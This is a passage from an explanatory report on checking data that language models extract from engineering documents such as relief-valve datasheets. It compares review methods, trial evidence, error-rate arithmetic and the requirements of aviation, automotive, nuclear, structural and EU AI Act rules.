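The method's weak point is that an analyst chooses the level by judgement. In 2021 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a newer model in which the analyst assesses how the first failure changes the next person's situation. For a reviewer of extracted data, the obvious change is that a wrong number is already on the screen.

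Hospitals have the same problem when one nurse checks another's work. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The second nurse then expects to see 5 units. A review screen that shows "set pressure: 100 bar" and asks for confirmation likewise leads the reviewer to expect that value.

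Independent checks are also rare, even where double checking is mandatory. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) describes a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses complied with mandatory double checking more than 90 percent of the time, but only 1 percent of drug administrations had an independent check. Where double checking was mandatory, it had no significant association with the number of medication errors.

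In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) found similar habits at a British nuclear site. Two-person checks had become superficial. Some staff assumed somebody else would spot any errors, and others were reluctant to challenge a senior colleague. Watson and Sides recommend separating the two people in time and place, giving them different sources of information, and making sure the checker knows which failure the check is meant to prevent.

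### Trials with a language model

In recent trials, people working with a language model have been about as accurate as people working without one, and usually faster. The largest trial is reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025). During six medical reviews, people extracted data from 63 studies in the usual way, and others checked values that versions of Claude had extracted from the same studies.

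The preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* gives an error rate of 9.0 percent with the model and 11.0 percent without it. Major error rates were similar, at 2.5 and 2.7 percent. The model saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or about 17 seconds for each of the roughly 148 values in an average study. Most errors in both groups were missing values, which a reviewer can easily overlook because there is nothing on the screen to compare with the source.

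*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a pilot in which two researchers were right on 85 percent of tasks when they could see a model's output and 80 percent when they couldn't. With the output, their average time per task fell from 114 to 83 seconds.

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a randomised trial in which people took 27.5 minutes with a model and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was 100 percent in both conditions, based on nine results with the model and 11 without. By the method in the section on testing, the error rate with the model could still be as high as 28 percent.

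These trials support using a model to help people extract data. They provide less evidence about over-reliance, because an overall error rate doesn't show what share of the model's mistakes the reviewers accepted. For example, if 9 percent of values are wrong after review, the reviewers caught most of the model's errors if it started with 40 percent wrong, but may have caught very few if it started with 10 percent wrong. Measuring that share requires recording the model's answers before review as well as the final ones.

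### Four ways to arrange a review

The hours below are for one field in each of 1,000 valve datasheets, assuming that a person takes one minute to compare a value with its source and two minutes to find the value unaided.

| Arrangement | Reviewer's task | Hours | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Compare each answer with its source | 17, plus corrections | Plausible wrong values; omissions |
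| Blind reading | Extract each value without seeing the system's answer; software compares the two | 33, plus settling mismatches | Errors that the reader and the system share |
| Flagged values only | Compare 150 doubtful values with their sources | 2.5, plus corrections | Every error that isn't flagged |
| Sample audit | Read 299 random values blind | 10, plus settling mismatches | Almost all errors outside the sample |

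Side-by-side review is the usual choice because it is quick, but the evidence for it is poor. In Barchard and Pace (2011), *Preventing human error*, 195 students each typed 30 sheets of data. Those who checked their typing by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who typed it once without checking. However, they were checking their own work, and ECRI notes that people are better at finding other people's errors.

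In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) asked 412 students to find planted errors. Entering the data again was slower but clearly more accurate than comparing by eye or reading aloud.

Blind reading works similarly, with the system supplying one set of entries and a person the other. The field on the screen is empty, so the system's 100 bar can't influence the reader. The reader would record 100 bar only by misreading the datasheet in the same way.

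Students who made errors during double entry in the 2019 experiment had made the two entries match, sometimes by changing a correct one. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve mismatches and directing attention back to the original sheet. For the valve register, that person could see the datasheet first, and the two competing values only after writing down an answer.

Blind reading is also slower. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a comparison on 30 medical trials in which two independent extractions produced significantly fewer errors than one extraction checked by a second person, but took 49 minutes longer on average. The final results of the medical analyses hardly changed, so the extra time may not be worthwhile when single errors have little effect.

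When people review only flagged values, the number of errors that remain depends on both the filter and the reviewer. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 part numbers were wrong and the filter flagged 15 of them. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of those 15 leaves six or seven errors in the register, including the five the filter missed, which is within the permitted 1 in 100. A reviewer who catches two-thirds leaves ten, which is the limit.

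Auditing only a sample leaves most errors in place. In *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract data from 2,289 research reports and had people audit 150 of them. The auditors found that 96.8 percent of fields were correct. That may be good enough for a survey of research trends, but if the other reports are similar, about 3 percent of their fields are still wrong.

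Mai and colleagues also checked all 18,273 supporting quotations against the original documents and found every one, counting close paraphrases. Some values were still wrong even though their quotations were real, and a reviewer who only confirms that the quotation exists would approve those errors.

### When review saves time

Side-by-side review is faster than manual extraction only if the system is right often enough. Suppose, as an assumption, that checking a value takes 1 minute, correcting a wrong one takes another 2, and extracting a value by hand takes 2. If a share *e* of the values is wrong and the reviewer finds every error, the average time per value is

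1 + 2*e* minutes

If 44 percent of the extracted values are wrong, the rate implied by 56 percent accuracy, review would take an average of 1.88 minutes per value, only 6 percent less than manual extraction. If 5 percent are wrong, it would take 1.1 minutes, or 45 percent less. For the 10,000 values in the register, manual extraction would take 333 hours, while review would take 313 hours at the higher error rate and 183 at the lower.

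With other times, review is faster when

*e* < (manual time − checking time) ÷ correction time

With the assumed times, the limit is 50 percent. If checking took 1.5 minutes because the reviewer had to search a long manual for each value, the limit would fall to 25 percent. Pointing the reviewer to the right page can therefore save as much time as using a better model.

A quick review isn't necessarily a good one, because a reviewer who misses errors spends less time on corrections. According to the formula, if 44 percent of the values are wrong before review and the reviewer catches only 63 percent of those errors, the average time falls from 1.88 to about 1.55 minutes, but 16 percent of the finished values are still wrong. A trial that measures time but not the remaining errors would make the careless reviewer look better.

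### When errors become rare

When a system makes fewer errors, reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. After a long run of correct values, people look more briefly and expect the next one to be correct too. At an error rate of 44 percent, a reviewer encounters an error every two or three values and stays alert. At one minute per value, a reviewer encounters an error about every 100 minutes if the rate is 1 percent, and about every 17 hours of work if it is 0.1 percent.

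Improving the system may therefore help less than expected. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 5 to 1 percent, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 80 to 50 percent as a result. The error rate after review falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, so the register has half as many errors even though the system makes a fifth as many.

Short sessions should help reviewers catch errors. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) recommends inspecting for no more than about two hours at a time, and notes that people find fewer errors when they work faster. In Bishop and McDaid's recordings, people who inspected more cells corrected more errors. Review software can record the time spent on each value, which can reveal when a reviewer approved values too quickly to have compared them with the datasheets, such as 100 set pressures in five minutes.

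### Planting errors to test the reviewers

The owner can measure the catch rate by putting known errors into the review queue. Software replaces some correct values with wrong ones, keeps a list of the changes hidden from the reviewers, and counts how many they correct. If they correct 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 66 to 90 percent.

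The share of planted errors that reviewers catch also gives an estimate of the real errors that remain. If they caught 80% of the planted errors and found eight real ones during the same test, there were probably about ten real errors to begin with (8 ÷ 0.8), so about two are still in the register. As in the test of the automatic checks, the planted errors have to resemble real ones, because obvious errors, such as a set pressure of 9,999 bar, would make the reviewers' catch rate look too high.

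Planting too many errors would defeat the purpose by making errors common again. If a queue of 1,000 values has 10 real errors, adding 50 raises the error rate from 1 to 6 percent and probably makes the reviewers more alert than usual. Adding five has much less effect, but the owner would need ten such queues to collect 50 results.

Reviewers should know that the owner plants errors, but not where or when. The software must restore every original value before anyone uses the register, and a second program should confirm the restoration. Otherwise the test would put wrong set pressures into the plant's records.

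### Reading the set pressures

Blind reading is affordable for the relief valves if the owner limits it to set pressure, the field where it is needed. Reading the 1,000 set pressures at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, or 17 two-hour sessions, and costs $2,400 at the $72 an hour used earlier. Reading all 10,000 values this way would take about 333 hours and cost $24,000.

Suppose the system gets 1 percent of the set pressures wrong. A side-by-side reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors leaves one wrong value in 1,000, which is 100 times the permitted rate. With blind reading, if whoever settles the mismatches makes no mistakes, an error survives only when the reader and the system record the same wrong number. If the reader's error rate is 0.29 percent, the rate for typing from a form, and the two make errors independently, both will be wrong on about 3 values in 100,000. In most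 of those cases the two wrong numbers would differ, and software would catch the mismatch.

The result depends almost entirely on how often the system and the reader make the same mistake. To stay within 1 in 100,000, the system can repeat no more than about 1 in 290 of the reader's mistakes (0.00001 ÷ 0.0029). A few smudged datasheets could push the rate above that. The reader should therefore work from the original document instead of the converted text the system received, and should be able to mark a value as unreadable. Somebody can then look up those valves in the manufacturer's records or read the pressure from the nameplate.

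## What standards and professional rules require

Many engineering standards require little evidence that a software tool is trustworthy if people or other reliable checks verify its output. If nothing verifies the output, somebody has to show that the tool itself is trustworthy, and the evidence must be stronger when the possible harm is greater.

None of the standards and laws discussed here sets an accuracy percentage for language-model extraction. Most predate the technology, and they regulate how people work rather than how often a system may be wrong. The closest equivalent was the set of error limits for aeronautical data that ICAO withdrew in 2013. The owner of the hypothetical valve register therefore has to choose a permitted error rate for each field, whichever rules apply.

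### Tool qualification in aviation software

The main standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts the standard as one way to comply with its airworthiness rules, as explained in its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gives closely matching guidance in its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

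DO-178C lists objectives that developers must meet, such as confirming that the source code follows the project's coding standard. According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, developers who use a tool to meet an objective must qualify the tool if nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it works correctly for a particular use.

The evidence required depends on what an error in the tool could do and on the level of the aircraft software. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects. Tool qualification levels (TQLs) run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least demanding.

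| What the tool could do wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when developers have also dropped or reduced other checks because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with the other checks still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose an extraction system reads engine limits from a manual and writes them into a data file that level A software uses in flight. If nobody verifies the file, a misread limit goes into the aircraft, so the system needs TQL-1. If the system instead only reads test reports and flags results outside their limits, it could miss a fault but not create one, so TQL-5 is enough. If the developer then cancels another review because the system has already read the reports, the requirement rises to TQL-4.

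Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains why the last case requires a stricter level. DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors, and the developer is using the tool to remove one of them. A developer who can't produce the evidence for TQL-4 may still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but then can't use it to justify dropping the other check.

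### Could a language model qualify?

A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the evidence for each level. In outline, the work has four steps:

1. The user writes down what the tool has to do.
2. The developer turns this into detailed requirements that cover every function, including the ways the tool can fail and how it should respond.
3. The developer tests the tool against those requirements.
4. The user installs the tool where it will work, tests it there, and confirms that the original requirements were complete.

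An engineer could do the first and last steps for an extraction system, and the last resembles the test on the owner's real documents described earlier. The middle steps are much harder because a language model learns its behaviour from examples, so there is no written list of its functions. The company that trained the model can't list every way it might misread a datasheet.

DO-330 lets the buyer of an off-the-shelf tool fill gaps in the supplier's records, but a buyer can't reconstruct the development of a model that another company trained. TQL-1 therefore looks unattainable for a language model whose values go straight into an aircraft. TQL-5 looks easier to meet because it depends mainly on evidence that the user can produce.

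According to Pothon, the committee behind DO-330 wanted assurance that tools are "at least as dependable as the manual processes that they are replacing". For an extraction system that replaces one person typing from a form, this would mean matching an error rate of about 0.3 percent. If the system also replaces the colleague who checked the typing, it has to be as dependable as the two people together.

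Qualification covers only one use of the tool, on one aircraft system, so a vendor can't sell an extraction system that is already qualified for every customer. Under FAA guidance, the developer should analyse the effects of any change to the tool or its working environment. A new model version would count as a change to the tool, even if the provider described it as an improvement.

### Tool confidence in road vehicles

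ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, and its part 8 covers software tools. Engineers rate each use of a tool twice. Tool impact (TI) describes whether a malfunction could put an error into a safety-related part of the vehicle or hide one that is already there. Tool error detection (TD) describes how likely other measures are to prevent or catch the malfunction. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* explains the ratings, which combine into a tool confidence level (TCL):

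| | TD1: high confidence that errors will be caught | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: errors can't affect safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: errors could affect safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1, the highest confidence level, needs no qualification, while one at TCL2 or TCL3 does.

Suppose an extraction system reads the maximum operating temperature of a brake controller's chip from a datasheet and enters it in a design calculation. A wrong value could contribute to a brake failure, so the impact is TI2. The detection rating depends on how the value is reviewed. The ratings below are illustrative judgements.

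| What happens to the extracted value | Detection | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the datasheet blind and software compares the two values | TD1 | TCL1 |
| A person compares the value with the datasheet on one screen | TD1 or TD2 | TCL1 or TCL2 |
| No person checks it, but software compares it with an independent record | TD2 | TCL2 |
| No person checks it, and software tests only its format | TD3 | TCL3 |

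The same model can therefore need no qualification in one project and a great deal in another. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* describes TCL1 as suitable when the user's existing processes are highly likely to detect all potential errors. The standard doesn't define "high" as a percentage, so the engineer has to defend the rating. A reviewer who catches 63 percent of errors, as individuals did in Panko's spreadsheet experiment, would hardly justify TD1. Measuring how many planted errors a review catches would support a rating much better than merely having a review stage.

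ISO 26262 offers four methods for qualifying a tool: evidence from earlier use, an assessment of how the developer built the tool, testing, and development under a safety standard. At TCL3, it recommends the last two most strongly for the most safety-critical vehicle functions. Few buyers could show that a general-purpose language model was developed under a safety standard, so most would have to rely on testing, with the large samples described earlier.

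IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, also divides tools into three classes, as Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* notes. A T1 tool can't affect the safety system's program or data, a T2 tool can miss an error but can't create one, and a T3 tool can introduce an error into the program or data.

A spring-loaded relief valve is mechanical, so IEC 61508 doesn't cover a register used to maintain it. But if the owner used pressures from the same register to program an electronic shutdown system, the extraction system would probably be a T3 tool.

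### Independent verification at US nuclear plants

Nuclear rules emphasize checking the design more than qualifying the software that helped produce it. The basic US rule is *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, last amended in March 2026. It covers purchasing, maintenance and repair as well as design, so at a nuclear plant it would apply to the set pressure of a safety-related relief valve even if staff used the register only to order a replacement.

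The plant's owner must ensure that the design requirements are "correctly translated into specifications, drawings, procedures, and instructions". An extraction system that copies values from one document to another does part of this translation. The owner must also have the design verified, for example by a review, a different calculation method or a test. The verifiers must be "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", but may work for the same organisation.

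The rule leaves some room for automation. It doesn't require a person to compare every value with its source, and it allows controls to vary with the equipment's importance to safety. But the phrase "individuals or groups" makes it hard to argue that a second language model could be the independent verifier.

*Configuration Management* (2003), a US Department of Energy standard for its own facilities, requires independent verification of a design change to confirm that the design inputs are correctly identified. A verifier who accepted a table of extracted values and checked only the later arithmetic would not meet that requirement. A contractor should check whether the edition named in the contract has the same requirement.

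Several other parts of Appendix B would affect an extraction system:

- An owner who delegates quality-assurance work to a contractor remains responsible for it.
- The owner must assess suppliers' quality control at intervals that reflect the importance and complexity of what they supply.
- Inspection records must identify the inspector or data recorder.
- After a significant error, the owner must find the cause and prevent a repetition.

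The last duty is hard to meet with a language model, because often nobody can explain why it misread a digit. If the system logged each stage, the owner can at least find out whether the error came from the scan, the file conversion, the prompt or the model.

In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed an alternative to these rules as part of a revision of reactor licensing. The alternative, Appendix T, is a shorter set of quality-assurance criteria. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), it would let plants apply different requirements to different equipment and would remove NRC oversight of some suppliers.

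The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, reviewed the plan in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Appendix T would be voluntary and limited to plants that repeat an earlier design with no change to the safety equipment. It would add requirements for software quality, which Appendix B doesn't address separately. NRC staff told the committee that Appendix T supports all the attributes of quality in Appendix B, so a plant that switched shouldn't assume it could drop independent verification.

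Appendix T was still a proposal in late October 2026. On October 22, the NRC finalised a separate rule on the use of test data from government reactors, which *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes as the first major reactor rule change completed under the same presidential order.

### Levels of checking for structures

In structural engineering, the checker's independence increases with the consequences of a failure. EN 1990, the European standard for the basis of structural design, gives a three-level scale in an annex to its 2002 edition, and the second-generation edition, which European countries are now adopting, keeps a similar one. CG 300 sets categories from 0 to 3 for bridges and other structures on Britain's major roads.

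| Consequences or complexity | EN 1990 (2002) | CG 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The designer checks the work | Another engineer checks it, who may be on the design team (categories 0 and 1) |
| Medium | Other people check it under the organisation's procedures | A separate team checks it, which may be from the same organisation (category 2) |
| High | A different organisation checks it | A different organisation checks it (category 3) |

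EN 1990 gives a farm building as an example of low consequences of failure and a grandstand as an example of high ones. A person checks the design even at the lowest level.

These scales govern who checks a design but don't cover how the designer obtained the input values, so an engineer could use an extraction system at any level. But the check loses much of its independence if the checker starts from the same extracted values. If the system has misread a steel grade, the designer and the checking organisation can both calculate correctly and still overestimate the beam's strength.

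The checker should therefore take the critical inputs from the original drawings and datasheets. On a large structure, this may mean rereading a few dozen values rather than several thousand, because many inputs have little effect on the result.

### Responsibility for signed work

An engineer who signs or seals a design accepts professional responsibility for it. Professional bodies have so far applied this principle to AI unchanged. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in 2024 stating that AI can't be held accountable and can't replace a licensed engineer's judgement.

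In Case 24-02, the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers considered a hypothetical engineer who used AI to help produce design documents and gave them only a cursory review. The client then found inconsistent dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had not kept proper control of the design work, though it didn't consider the use of AI unethical in itself.

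In Britain, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) published a professional standard on AI in September 2025, and it took effect on 9 March 2026. Surveyors must use their professional judgement to assess whether an AI output is reliable, and record that assessment in writing when the output has a material effect on their service. When a firm produces too many outputs to assess individually, the standard provides for random sampling at regular intervals.

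Sampling is the closest any of these professional texts comes to allowing values that no person has read. It suits work such as sorting a large archive of leases, but it isn't enough for set pressures. RICS regulates surveyors, so its standard doesn't protect an engineer who seals a pressure-relief calculation.

The engineer who signs a calculation based on the valve register is responsible for a misread set pressure, whether the error came from a colleague or a model. A vendor's contract might give the engineer's firm some compensation, but it doesn't transfer the engineer's professional duty. Before signing, the engineer needs to know which values nobody has checked and what evidence supports them.

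### When the EU AI Act applies

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an engineering tool can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

The first covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as machinery, a lift or pressure equipment, when an outside body must assess the product. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. An office tool that reads valve datasheets isn't normally a component of any valve, but a model built into a machine to read a label and set the machine's pressure limit might well be a safety component.

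The second category covers a list of uses, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A gas company that used an extraction system only to plan maintenance would probably be outside this category. If the system's output automatically set the alarm limits on a gas network, the company would need legal advice.

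The Act also exempts some systems on that list if they perform only a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One example in the introductory text is turning unstructured data into structured data, which is close to a definition of extraction. The exemption is less useful in safety-critical fields, because a provider would struggle to show no significant risk if an unreviewed value controlled a safety device. It also doesn't apply to safety components of regulated products.

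| Use of the extraction system | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Fills a maintenance register that staff consult | Not high-risk |
| Sorts a gas company's archive of datasheets | Not high-risk |
| Automatically sets alarm limits on a gas network | Possibly high-risk |
| Sets a pressure limit from inside a machine that needs outside assessment | Probably high-risk |

The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't require a person to check every output. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces, with some exceptions.

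An engineer could therefore meet the oversight duty for a high-risk extraction system and still leave many of the extracted values unread. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use, but it doesn't define that level as a percentage. A stated accuracy of 99 percent would help a buyer only if the instructions also listed which documents and fields the provider had tested.

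The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since July 27, 2026, postponed providers' high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay doesn't affect existing product-safety law, so the owner of the relief valves has to meet the rules for pressure equipment in the meantime.

### The review that operators keep

Organisations already use language models and related tools with safety-critical documents, but the best-known public examples keep people between the output and its use.

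In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, announced that it would use Microsoft's AI to help prepare applications for nuclear permits and licences. The system gathers material from existing technical documents and drafts the engineering and safety reports, but it doesn't perform the safety analysis. Staff check and refine the drafts, and the regulator then reviews the application. An error in an extracted value would therefore affect a reactor only if both the applicant's staff and the regulator's missed it, although neither group necessarily compares each number with its source.

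In 2025, Los Angeles County began offering automated plan checks to people rebuilding after that January's wildfires. The software, eCheck from the Australian company Archistar, compares a building's plans with local planning and building rules. Applicants use it to find problems before they submit their plans, and county staff still review the plans and decide whether to issue the permit. The county reviewer therefore has a chance to find a problem the software misses, such as a narrow exit, while a problem reported wrongly takes up some of the applicant's time.

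In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that it would install a search system from Atomic Canyon at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The system finds relevant pages in the plant's large archive, and staff then read the documents themselves. This avoids most wrong and invented values because staff take the numbers from the original pages. However, the search could still miss a later revision without staff realising.

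The Snam system for gas plants similarly supports the staff who register equipment. None of these operators appears to have published the error rate that remains after review. Another plant can copy their procedures, but it would have to measure that rate itself.
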